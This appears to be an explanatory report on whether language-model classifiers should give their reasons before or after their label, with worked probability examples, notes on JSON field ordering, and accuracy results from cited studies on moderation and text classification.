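# Explain-then-decide versus decide-then-explain in language-model classification

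## What are the two orders, and why compare them?

Explain-then-decide and decide-then-explain are two ways to have a language model sort a text into a category and give reasons for the result. In explain-then-decide, the model writes the reasons before the category, and in decide-then-explain it writes them after. The model, the text and the rules can be the same in both.

The order can matter because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it: the instructions, the text being classified, and whatever the model has written so far. Depending on the settings, the model either always picks the most likely token or picks partly by chance. The process repeats until the model produces a special stop token (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*). The written reasons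 are therefore among the inputs to the category only if the model writes them first.

### One comment, two prompts

Suppose a forum bans personal attacks, and a user writes under a photograph of a badly parked car, "Only an idiot would park there. Read the sign next time." Moderators could disagree about whether this breaks the rule, because it calls somebody an idiot but could also be read as a general complaint about parking. The comment, the prompts and the replies here are invented.

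| | Explain-then-decide | Decide-then-explain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | This forum bans personal attacks. Read the comment. First write one or two sentences of reasons. Then write a label: keep or remove. | This forum bans personal attacks. Read the comment. First write a label: keep or remove. Then write one or two sentences of reasons. |
| Possible reply | The comment calls the driver an idiot and then addresses the driver directly, so it is an insult aimed at a person. Label: remove. | Label: remove. The comment calls the driver an idiot and then addresses the driver directly, so it is an insult aimed at a person. |

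The two replies contain the same words, so a user who received the label and the reasons in a notice from the forum could not tell which the model had written first.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the difference in symbols. Here x is the comment, y is the label, z is the reasons, and the bar means "given". Decide-then-explain draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). Explain-then-decide draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z).

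Most papers call deciding first predict-then-explain (P-E or PE) and explaining first explain-then-predict (E-P or EP). *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, uses "answer-first" and "rationale-first". *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts "decide-then-explain" with "think-then-act", and switches between them by changing only the prompt, without retraining the model.

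It is hard to swap the order without changing anything else. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT label film reviews as positive or negative and score every word for importance. In their explain-then-decide prompt, they asked for the importance of each word, on a scale from negative to positive sentiment, and then for the label. In their decide-then-explain prompt, they asked how important each word had been to the model's own classification. Because they asked the model to analyse a review in one prompt and explain a decision in the other, a difference between the results could come from the wording as well as the order.

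### How both orders came into use

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) named both orders and trained models to use them. They started from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers added a written explanation for each pair's label. For example, if the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed, the label is "contradiction" and the explanation is that holding a stick requires using one's hands.

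Camburu and colleagues' PredictAndExplain model chose a label and then wrote an explanation that began from that label. They wanted to see whether a standard classifier could learn to justify its labels. Their ExplainThenPredict model used two separately trained networks, one to write an explanation from the sentence pair and the other to predict the label from that explanation alone. They thought this was the more natural way to solve the task. It was slightly less accurate than PredictAndExplain, but more of its explanations were correct.

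Other researchers had the opposite intuition. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) repeat a criticism from earlier work that it is odd to write an explanation before settling what it is meant to explain. They argue that a network that does so must already be predicting the label implicitly. At the time, the most common design for free-text reasons was a single model trained to produce the label and reasons together.

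Putting reasons first became common through a different line of work. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the model a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out before the answer. They called these steps a chain of thought, partly because explanations in earlier work usually came after the answer. The method improved results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. With eight examples, Google's PaLM model set a new record on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When Wei and colleagues put the steps after the answer instead, the model did about as well as it did with no steps.

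That result is about arithmetic and may not carry over to sorting comments. The gains were largest on the hardest problems and very small or negative on the easiest set, where one step is enough. Deciding whether to keep or remove a comment often looks more like those one-step problems. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested both orders on questions about short passages and found that neither was consistently better.

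People who build classifiers now use both orders. The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for businesses that use the company's Claude models, is decide-then-explain. The model first fills in a true-or-false "violation" field, then lists the categories of violation, and finally writes an explanation, but only if it has found a violation. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, publishes a moderation prompt with the same sequence. For sorting customer-support tickets, however, Anthropic offers a prompt in which the model writes its analysis before the label.

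One reason to put the label first in moderation is cost. Anthropic's guide uses the example of a platform with a billion posts a month, where the model flags 3 per cent and writes 50 tokens about each. At the guide's price for its small Haiku 5.5 model, that output costs $750 a month. If the model had to write 50 tokens of reasons before every label, the output would cost about $25,000 a month. A model that writes the label first can skip the reasons for the 97 per cent of posts it doesn't flag, which nobody will ask about.

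The distinction is less clear for models trained to reason at length before they answer, because a model prompted to put the label first may already have written reasoning that the user doesn't see.

### Terms

Researchers use different terms, some of which overlap in meaning. Each term below has one meaning throughout this report and is illustrated with the parking comment.

- Label: the category the model assigns to an input. Here it is "remove".
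- Rationale: the reasons the model writes for its label, as free text ("it insults the driver") or as quoted evidence ("Only an idiot would park there").
- Faithfulness: how far a rationale reports what in fact produced the label. If the model removes anything that contains the word "idiot", a rationale about the second sentence addressing the driver is unfaithful.
- Plausibility: how convincing a rationale looks to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. "It insults the driver" would satisfy many moderators, whatever had moved the label.
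- Stability: how little the label or the rationale changes when someone runs the same case again. Nine "remove" labels in ten runs are steadier than five.
- Label-rationale agreement: whether a reader of the rationale would expect the label that goes with it. "This is a general complaint and attacks nobody", next to the label "remove", fails.

The word "consistency" is especially confusing because sources use it differently. Ye and Durrett use it for agreement between a label and its rationale. In Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide to testing applications, it covers whether a user who asks the same question twice gets similar answers, which is close to stability. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might change its label on every second run but write a rationale that fits the label each time.

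Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading a rationale, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its label would not need one. Human ratings of rationales therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a strict test will always find some failure. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the written rationale, from explanatory faithfulness, where the rationale correctly names what influenced the label. Only a rationale written before the label can have causal faithfulness.

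### Who reads the reasons

When a model removes a comment, rejects a job application or gives an essay a low mark, the person affected cannot look inside the model. The written rationale may be all they have to go on, and an auditor may have little more. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, list moderation, résumé screening, grading and medical decisions as tasks where a human auditor should be able to check for mistakes, bias and irrelevant evidence. This assumes that a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad label.

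Elbakian and Carton also made up a case in which the model's explanation is wrong. A user praises the barbecue at a new restaurant, with a mild swear word for emphasis. The model labels the comment "remove" and explains that the swear word is a personal attack. They show this reply with the label first and again with the reasoning first. A reader who saw only the stated reason could easily accept it in either version, but quoting the whole sentence about barbecue reveals the mistake. The form of the rationale can therefore matter as much to an auditor as whether it comes before or after the label.

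A rationale can also omit a factor that affected the decision. Siegel and colleagues cite a study of eight leading models on hiring, loan and university-admission decisions. Gender, race, religion and even the formality of the writing affected the results without appearing in the models' explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. The judge would have more reason to be cautious if there were no explanation.

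Which reasons people see depends on the order and on what the operator does with the output. In Anthropic's moderation guide, the explanation field tells users why the system flagged their message, and the model writes it after the label. If the model wrongly lets a threat through, the prompt produces no explanation, so an auditor has only the label. For automated grading, Anthropic advises having the model think before it scores and then discarding the reasoning, on the ground that thinking first improves the grading. A student marked by such a system might get a more accurate grade but no reasons for it.

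Someone choosing between the orders therefore needs to know at least three things: which gives more correct labels, which gives more consistent output when a case is repeated, and which gives rationales that report what really produced the label. One order may do better on some measures and worse on others, even within a single experiment. Ye and Durrett gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 250 simple questions about invented people, such as which of them spends time with a student. It answered 58.4 per cent correctly when it gave its reasons first, against 54.8 per cent when it gave the answer first. Its reasons-first rationales were also true to the supplied facts more often, 72.8 per cent of the time against 51.6, but they agreed with the answer in only 64.8 per cent of cases, against 95.2 per cent with the answer first. On a second set of questions, which included misleading paragraphs,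 reasons-first was again more accurate, and this time its rationales also agreed with the answer more often, in 91.2 per cent of cases against 82. Agreement between rationale and answer was therefore not a reliable guide to which order was more accurate.

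## What can influence what in each order?

A label can depend on a written rationale only in explain-then-decide, and a rationale can depend on a written label only in decide-then-explain. Write x for the comment, y for the label and e for the rationale (the z in Sun's notation). The probability that the model writes a particular rationale and a particular label is then:

- explain-then-decide: P(e | x) · P(y | x, e)
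- decide-then-explain: P(y | x) · P(e | x, y)

If all the terms come from one joint distribution, both products equal the joint probability P(e, y | x) by the chain rule of probability, and the order does not affect how often the model removes a comment. With a real language model, the terms generally do not come from one joint distribution, so the order can matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a user congratulates a friend and calls her a word that is a slur from a stranger but affectionate between friends. The comment and numbers are invented, and the model can write only two rationales. With an explain-then-decide prompt, it writes "contains a slur" with probability 0.4 and "friendly praise" with probability 0.6. It then writes "remove" with probability 0.95 after the slur rationale and 0.10 after the praise rationale.

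| Rationale | Probability of the rationale | Probability of "remove" after it | Rationale and "remove" | Rationale and "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Friendly praise | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Over a thousand runs, the model would remove the comment about 440 times.

If a decide-then-explain prompt drew on the same joint distribution, the model would write "remove" with probability 0.44 and then "contains a slur" with probability 0.38 / 0.44, or about 0.86. But when the prompt asks for the label first, this model writes "remove" with probability 0.55.

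The two orders can give different joint probabilities without violating the chain rule, because the model computes its probabilities from all the text before it, and the two prompts are different texts. Let x be the input, e the explanation, y the decision, and a and b the explain-then-decide and decide-then-explain instructions. The joint probability is P(e | x, a) · P(y | x, a, e) in the first order and P(y | x, b) · P(e | x, b, y) in the second. The chain rule holds within each prompt but does not require these two products to be equal. They could differ even under a single prompt that left the order up to the model, because "Contains a slur, remove" and "remove, contains a slur" are different strings, and a language model gives each string its own probability.

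Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that prompting one model in two ways in effect produces two models, so they did not directly compare the explanations from their two prompts. They also kept the full prompt when measuring how much a single word mattered, because a shorter one would have tested a different classifier. To test "like" in "I really like this movie", they deleted the word, ran the sentence again with the full prompt, including the request for an explanation, and discarded the new explanation.

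ChatGPT's rationales differed between the two orders. When it scored every word of a review before giving the label, it used an average of 2.7 distinct values per sentence, compared with 5.7 when it gave the label first. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the prompts.

### One label, or a probability

Many classifiers use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely continuation. In the example, with explain-then-decide, the model writes "friendly praise" (0.6 versus 0.4) and then "keep", which has probability 0.90 after that rationale. With decide-then-explain, it writes "remove" (0.55 versus 0.45). The same model gives opposite labels to the same comment, and each prompt would return the same label every time it was run.

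When the label comes first, greedy decoding picks the more likely label under that prompt, at least if each label is a single token, but it may not when the rationale comes first. If "remove" had probability 0.30 after "friendly praise", instead of the 0.10 in the table, its overall probability would be 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56, and most sampled runs would remove the comment. Greedy decoding would still write "friendly praise" and then "keep", because it follows only the most likely rationale. Real rationales make this harder to predict, since the model generates them token by token and can express one reason in thousands of ways.

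An operator may want a probability as well as a label, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human. When the label comes first, the operator can read the probability of "remove", 0.55, directly if the interface reports token probabilities. When the rationale comes first, the figure in the original example is either 0.95 or 0.10, depending on which rationale the model has just written, and never the overall probability of 0.44. Each figure is correct given its rationale but leaves out the uncertainty about which rationale the model would write. If the operator sends everything between 0.3 and 0.7 to a moderator, this comment goes to a moderator under decide-then-explain but not under explain-then-decide. To estimate the 0.44, the operator would have to run the case many times and either count the labels or average the probabilities that follow each rationale.

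Huang and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked ChatGPT to write its confidence as a number. That number is also text, so it too depends on what comes before it. They show ChatGPT's output for one review in both orders, using prompts that asked only for the three most important words. ChatGPT chose the same three words and the same positive label both times, but its confidence was 0.9 when it wrote the words first and 0.8 when it wrote the label first. This is a single example, but it shows that stated confidence can depend on the prompt as well as the review.

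### What can still act on a label that comes first

Once the model has written the label "remove", a later rationale cannot change that label. The model may then write that the word was affectionate and the comment harmless, but software that reads the label will still remove the comment. If the prompt then asks for a revised label, the new label can depend on the rationale, so the second decision is explain-then-decide.

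A request for a rationale can influence the label even when the rationale comes afterwards, because the model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with such an effect. ChatGPT correctly labelled 92 of 100 sentences from film reviews when asked only for a label and a confidence score, 88 when also asked to score every word after giving the label, and 83 when asked to list a few important words after giving the label. The difference of four sentences could easily be chance, though the difference of nine is harder to dismiss. The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the label-only prompt left out a line telling the model to do its best even if the sentence made no sense.

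When the label comes first, an operator can save money by stopping the model as soon as it has written the label, without changing the label. Deleting the request for reasons from the prompt would also save money, but it might change the label.

Example explanations in the prompt can also affect a label that comes first. For example, a decide-then-explain prompt might include five sample comments, each with a label followed by a rationale, and one rationale might be that an insult counts as an attack only if it is aimed at a person. The model reads that rationale before it labels the new comment. Such examples do not always help. They made little difference in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test, where the steps came after the answer. If an operator sends several comments in one conversation, the rationale for the first comment can also influence the label of the second.

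A rationale written after the label may still describe what produced the label, since the model could have detected a slur, for example, before writing either. The order of the text cannot show whether the label is already fixed before the model writes any reasons.

### When software sets the order

Developers often ask for output in JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that a program can pick out the label. They can supply a schema that lists the fields and the type of content each one holds. Some services enforce the schema through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the format at each step. If the schema puts "label" before "reasons", the model has to generate the label first, even if the prompt's instructions put reasoning first.

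Developers have sometimes reversed the order by accident. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words, and they wanted the reasoning first. In JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore had no written reasoning to draw on when it answered, and it did much worse than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. On four classification tasks, however, including medical diagnosis and sorting financial texts, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better. They suggest that it helped by limiting the possible answers.

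Google's Gemini interface used to put fields in alphabetical order by default, which could reverse the order a developer had chosen. A user quotes the documentation saying so in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer was using Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort presentation slides into categories. The schema listed "reasoning" before "primary_categories", but the model filled in the categories first, because p comes before r. When the developer renamed "reasoning" to "explanation", it moved to the front. Another developer, in *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, found that the model was writing a country code before the reasoning meant to produce it.

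One person who replied to the developer with the slides said that changing the prompt did not help, and suggested field names such as "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories" instead. Google had a setting for field order, but a user in *Generating the structured output in a specific order* found that it did not seem to work in AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models. A developer who looked only at the finished output could easily have missed the problem, since a program finds a JSON field by name, not by position. The developer with the slides noticed it by watching the model's output arrive piece by piece.

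Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the interface now keeps the order of the schema for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A decision can still come before its reasons in a schema that seems to put reasons first, as the announcement's moderation example shows. The model must fill in one of two forms. The spam form starts with "reason" and then gives the type of spam, while the other form starts with "summary" and then records whether the content is safe. The model therefore chooses between spam and not spam when it writes the name of the first field, before it gives any reason.

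Other current interfaces also follow the schema's order, with some exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the output keeps that order and every field is required. The older JSON mode, still available, guarantees only valid JSON, so developers who use it should check the order. The tools around a model can also change the order. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a user reports that OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing prompts, sometimes rearranged the schema when saving it.

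According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude writes all required fields before any optional ones, keeping the schema's order within each group. Suppose a moderation team lists "reasons" first and "label" second, but makes only the label required because most harmless comments don't need reasons. Claude will write the label first, so the team will unintentionally have a decide-then-explain classifier. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests making every field required. It also warns that Claude may refuse to fill in a field that asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

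### The cost of asking for a format

Putting the fields in the right order does not remove every effect of the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Some runs only requested the format in the prompt, while others also enforced it with constrained decoding.

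On the reasoning problems, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points across six models with downloadable weights, and enforcing the format lowered it by a further 1.6. The formats that Lee and colleagues print put the reasoning field before the answer field, so answering first cannot explain the loss in those formats. The loss may be related to reply length. The formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71 per cent of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed a lot in either direction.

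Without enforcement, three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing on average, and some of their scores rose. Lee and colleagues also chose problems that need a lot of reasoning, and they expect that the loss may be smaller on simpler tasks, so the 3.9-point loss is a poor estimate of what a moderation team would lose.

Requiring a specific output format sometimes improves the order. On logic puzzles, the open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form replies by filling in a table of answers before it had worked through the clues, and early mistakes in the table led to more mistakes. A JSON schema with a reasoning field made it work through the clues first, and its accuracy rose. A prompt that leaves the format open can therefore produce decide-then-explain, even on a puzzle that takes several steps.

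These results complicate any comparison of the two orders. If one prompt asks for free text with the reasons first and the other asks for JSON with the label first, the format could account for some of the difference. A safer comparison keeps the format and wording the same and swaps only the two fields. When a developer supplies a schema, Anthropic also automatically adds a prompt, which the developer doesn't see, explaining the format to Claude.

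Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy on the reasoning problems by separating the reasoning from the formatting. In one version, the model answered freely, then put its answer into the required format in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it significantly in 2. In the other version, the model wrote a reasoning trace before its formatted reply, which improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11.

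If the model writes a reasoning trace r before it answers, a prompt that asks for the label first gives P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) · P(e | x, r, y). The label can then depend on the trace, but still not on the visible rationale e. Its probability is again conditional on text that could have come out differently, as it was after "contains a slur" or "friendly praise".

Current Claude models produce the reasoning trace before the visible reply, as Anthropic's *Thinking* describes, and developers cannot switch it off in Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. By default, these models return none of its text. The model can skip the trace when a request is simple, so the same decide-then-explain prompt might produce hidden reasoning before the label for a difficult comment and none for an easy one.

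How a developer collects the label also affects whether the model reasons first. Some developers force the model to return the label through a tool call, a structured message meant for another program. On Claude models that allow this, the forced call comes at the very start of the reply, with no reasoning trace before it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool calls, but Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's moderation example, is not listed as an exception. A team using Haiku 5.5 could therefore lose the reasoning before the label by using a forced tool call instead of a JSON schema.

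## Which order gives more accurate labels when a model is prompted?

Neither order is reliably more accurate. On most text classification tests, swapping the order changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and which order does better varies. Explaining first has a clear advantage mainly on problems that take several steps.

### Five sets of documents

Elbakian and Carton tested both orders on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024. They took 300 items from each of five datasets:

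- MultiRC: is a proposed answer to a question about a short passage correct?
- SciFact: does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it, or do neither?
- WikiAttack: does a Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack?
- Evidence Inference: did one medical treatment raise an outcome, lower it, or make no significant difference, compared with another?
- HealthFC: does a medical review or trial support a health claim, refute it, or leave it open?

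The model wrote its rationale, a list of quotations from the document, in a JSON field before or after the label. Each prompt contained two solved examples for every possible label. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for both orders and for prompts that asked for no rationale.

| Dataset | GPT-4, no rationale | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, reasons first | Gemini, no rationale | Gemini, label first | Gemini, reasons first |
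|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Deciding first did better in seven of the ten comparisons. Elbakian and Carton found a statistically significant difference in three, where GPT-4 did better by 3.6 to 5.2 points when deciding first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. None of Gemini's differences was significant. Their summary concludes that order does not matter, but their discussion of GPT-4 says that having to justify a label in advance seems to make the model slightly less accurate. GPT-4's results in the table fit the second conclusion better.

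Evidence Inference is the only dataset on which GPT-4 did better with reasons first, but its score there excludes the 40 per cent of articles for which it failed to return a valid quotation. It labelled 159 of the remaining 179 articles correctly, or 88.8 per cent. If the 121 missing articles were harder than average, that score is too high. GPT-4 also failed to quote from 15 per cent of the HealthFC documents, but explaining first did worse on that dataset even with the missing cases excluded.

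Asking for quotations seems to have helped even when the model chose the label before quoting anything. In nine of the ten comparisons, accuracy was higher with the label first than with no rationale at all. Some of these gains are small enough to be chance, but GPT-4 gained 10 points on HealthFC and 6 on Evidence Inference. The gains probably came from the solved examples in the prompt, which showed the model which passages supported each label. If accuracy rises when a developer adds a reasoning field before the label, it is therefore worth checking whether the field works as well after it.

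Quoting first may have hurt GPT-4 because a request for evidence implies that there is some. A harmless comment contains no attack to quote, and if the model quotes the rudest phrase anyway, it has written a reason to answer "attack" just before it has to answer. When GPT-4 explained first on WikiAttack, human annotators had marked 85 per cent of what it quoted as part of an attack in cases where it chose the right label, but only 18 per cent where it chose the wrong one. Elbakian and Carton give these figures only for the reasons-first prompt, so this explanation is a guess.

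### Mistakes in school essays

A much larger comparison found even smaller differences. For *FEANEL*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 essays by school pupils learning English, in which teachers marked about 8,700 mistakes. For each mistake, GPT-4o had to choose one of 29 types, such as a wrong preposition or verb tense, rate the severity from 1 to 5, and write an explanation for the pupil. It gave the severity and type before the explanation in one version and after it in the other.

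They tried both orders with two prompts. The short prompt only listed the types of mistake. The detailed prompt defined each type and each level of severity, and included a worked example. The table shows the percentage of mistakes that GPT-4o assigned to the right type.

| Prompt | Essays | Label first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Elementary school | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| Short | Secondary school | 66.8 | 67.6 |
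| Detailed | Elementary school | 66.6 | 65.9 |
| Detailed | Secondary school | 72.0 | 72.6 |

Explaining first was slightly more accurate in three of the four rows, but deciding first was slightly more accurate for the elementary-school essays with the detailed prompt. Every difference was less than one percentage point. Switching from the short prompt to the detailed one raised accuracy by four to five points in either order, so defining the categories helped far more than changing the order.

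The order also affected the explanations. Ye, Wang and colleagues used three scores for how closely the wording matched the teachers' explanations, which is only a rough measure of quality. With the short prompt, explaining first lowered all three scores on the secondary-school essays. With the detailed prompt, it raised all three on the elementary-school essays and two of the three on the secondary-school essays. Ye, Wang and colleagues suggest that the worked example showed GPT-4o how to write a good explanation before it had chosen a type. Explaining first also improved the severity ratings in one case, the elementary-school essays with the detailed prompt, where the average error fell from 0.78 to 0.70 on the five-point scale.

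### What 100 film reviews can show

Deciding first was also slightly more accurate in the film-review experiment by Huang and colleagues. ChatGPT labelled 88 of the 100 reviews correctly when it gave the label before scoring every word, 85 when it scored the words first, and 92 when it gave no rationale. When it listed only a few important words, it got 83 right with the label first and 80 with the words first. Both comparisons use the same 100 reviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

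A gap of three in 100 could easily arise by chance. Suppose both orders got 80 reviews right and 7 wrong, while 8 were right only with the label first and 5 only with the reasons first. These numbers are invented, but they add up to the reported scores of 88 and 85. A sign test looks only at the 13 reviews where the orders disagreed. If order made no difference, each of those reviews would be equally likely to favour either order, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5, in either direction, is

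p = 2 × P(at least 8 heads in 13 tosses) = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58.

A gap this large would appear more than half the time even if the order had no effect. No other split of the reviews would bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. The most favourable split has three reviews right only with the label first and none right only with the reasons first, and it gives a p of 0.25. If the orders kept disagreeing at the same rate, with the same 8-to-5 split, p would fall below 0.05 only with more than 600 reviews.

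The strength of the evidence depends on both the accuracy gap and the number of items on which the two orders gave different labels. A difference of 12 correct labels is strong evidence if the labels differed on 12 items, but weak evidence if they differed on 80. A paper that reports only two accuracy figures omits this number. The 3.6-point advantage for explaining first that Ye and Durrett reported on 250 questions needs the same caution.

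### When the reasons contain something the label needs

The best evidence for explaining first comes from arithmetic, where Wei and colleagues found that worked steps improved accuracy only when they came before the answer. The examples in the prompt contained the same steps whether they came before or after the answer, so the benefit did not come from helping the model access relevant knowledge.

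*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) compared answers with and without a chain of thought, using 14 models on 20 datasets, and also collected results from earlier papers. Writing the steps first improved accuracy a great deal in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. The paper did not test explanations written after the answer, so its results do not show how those would affect accuracy.

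Reasoning before answering can help when a classification task has an unstated intermediate step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. On questions about sport, all five were 7 to 11 points more accurate when they reasoned first. To judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi is plausible, for example, it helps to first write down which sport he plays. On questions about social situations, no model's accuracy changed by more than 3 points, and four of the five got slightly worse.

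A moderation rule can also have hidden steps. If a forum bans insults unless the user is quoting someone else, the model has to find the insult, work out who said it, and then apply the exception. Writing out these steps before giving the label might help. A rule that just bans rudeness has no such steps, so a sentence of reasons may add little to what the model has already inferred from the comment.

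The missing step can be very simple. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that included instructions to set out the situation and the task before the action and result, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. Jo then put the same method into the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also included an instruction to "lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

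In one of the failed runs, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and only then worked out, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash, so its answer could not use that reasoning. But the experiment used only one question, and the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways besides the order, so the result cannot show how much of the drop came from answering first.

The order may matter less for a diffusion language model, which fills in a page of blanks over many steps, in no fixed order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tested one such model, LLaDA, on mathematics problems, and its accuracy reached about 20 per cent whether the prompt put the answer before or after the reasoning. Such a model can fill in the reasoning before it settles the answer, even when the answer comes first in the text.

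### Two informal tests of JSON fields

Developers have tested the order by swapping two fields in a JSON schema, with conflicting results. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, gave GPT-4o a small set of reasoning puzzles three times. The model got 46.7 per cent right with the reasoning field first and 33.3 per cent with the answer field first. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide and overlap (35 to 58 per cent and 23 to 45 per cent), but a question-by-question comparison of the two orders found a significant difference (p below 0.01). The puzzles take several steps to solve, so the result fits the pattern in arithmetic.

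In the other test, from the undated blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, four GPT models classified paintings by style. GPT-4.1 scored 52.3 per cent with the answer first and 50.4 with the reasoning first. GPT-4o scored 49.6 per cent with the answer first and 51.0 with the reasoning first. The other two models' scores differed by less than half a point between the two orders.

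The post also describes a harder version, in which the model had to identify the style, look up its number, add two, and pick the string with that many letters. Reasoning first should have helped here, and it did raise the scores of GPT-4.1 mini (from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent) and GPT-4o mini (from 6.1 to 7.9 per cent). GPT-4o's score barely changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 7.8 to 6.5 per cent. The post gives no sample size or margin of error, and the scores are so low that a few lucky answers could affect the comparison.

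### When the label rests on an overall impression

Huang and colleagues thought that ChatGPT did worse with reasons first because they had asked for those reasons as a separate score for each word. The tone of a film review depends on how its words combine, which such scores cannot express. A label based on them may therefore be worse than one based on the review itself.

Newer results support this explanation. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested models on reviews from the same collection, but let them reason in ordinary sentences. It compared reasoning first with giving only a label, and ran every test five times. With reasoning first, the accuracy of four small models ranged from half a point higher to one and a half points lower. ChatGPT had lost seven points when it scored every word first, so the form of the rationale may matter more than its position on film reviews.

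The results for sarcasm were erratic, although it should be another case where an overall impression is enough. The table gives the accuracy of the same four models at deciding whether a tweet was sarcastic.

| Model | Label only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 58.6 |

Guo and colleagues take the large gains as a sign that reasoning helps a model pick up implied meanings. But the task has only two labels, so a score of 29 or 32 per cent is far worse than guessing. Gemma and Qwen were probably giving one label far too often, and reasoning first made them do so less. With reasons first, Llama lost 21 points, and all four models scored between 50 and 59 per cent, not much better than chance.

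Guo and colleagues found that reasoning first typically raised the scores of larger models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, by 1 to 3 per cent. Methods that sample or search through several lines of reasoning often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens, for little further gain. A business that classifies millions of posts might not think the extra tokens worth paying for. The gains can be larger for reasoning-trained models. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a five-way astronomy test, switching on the reasoning trace raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points.

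### Large gaps that are not about reasoning

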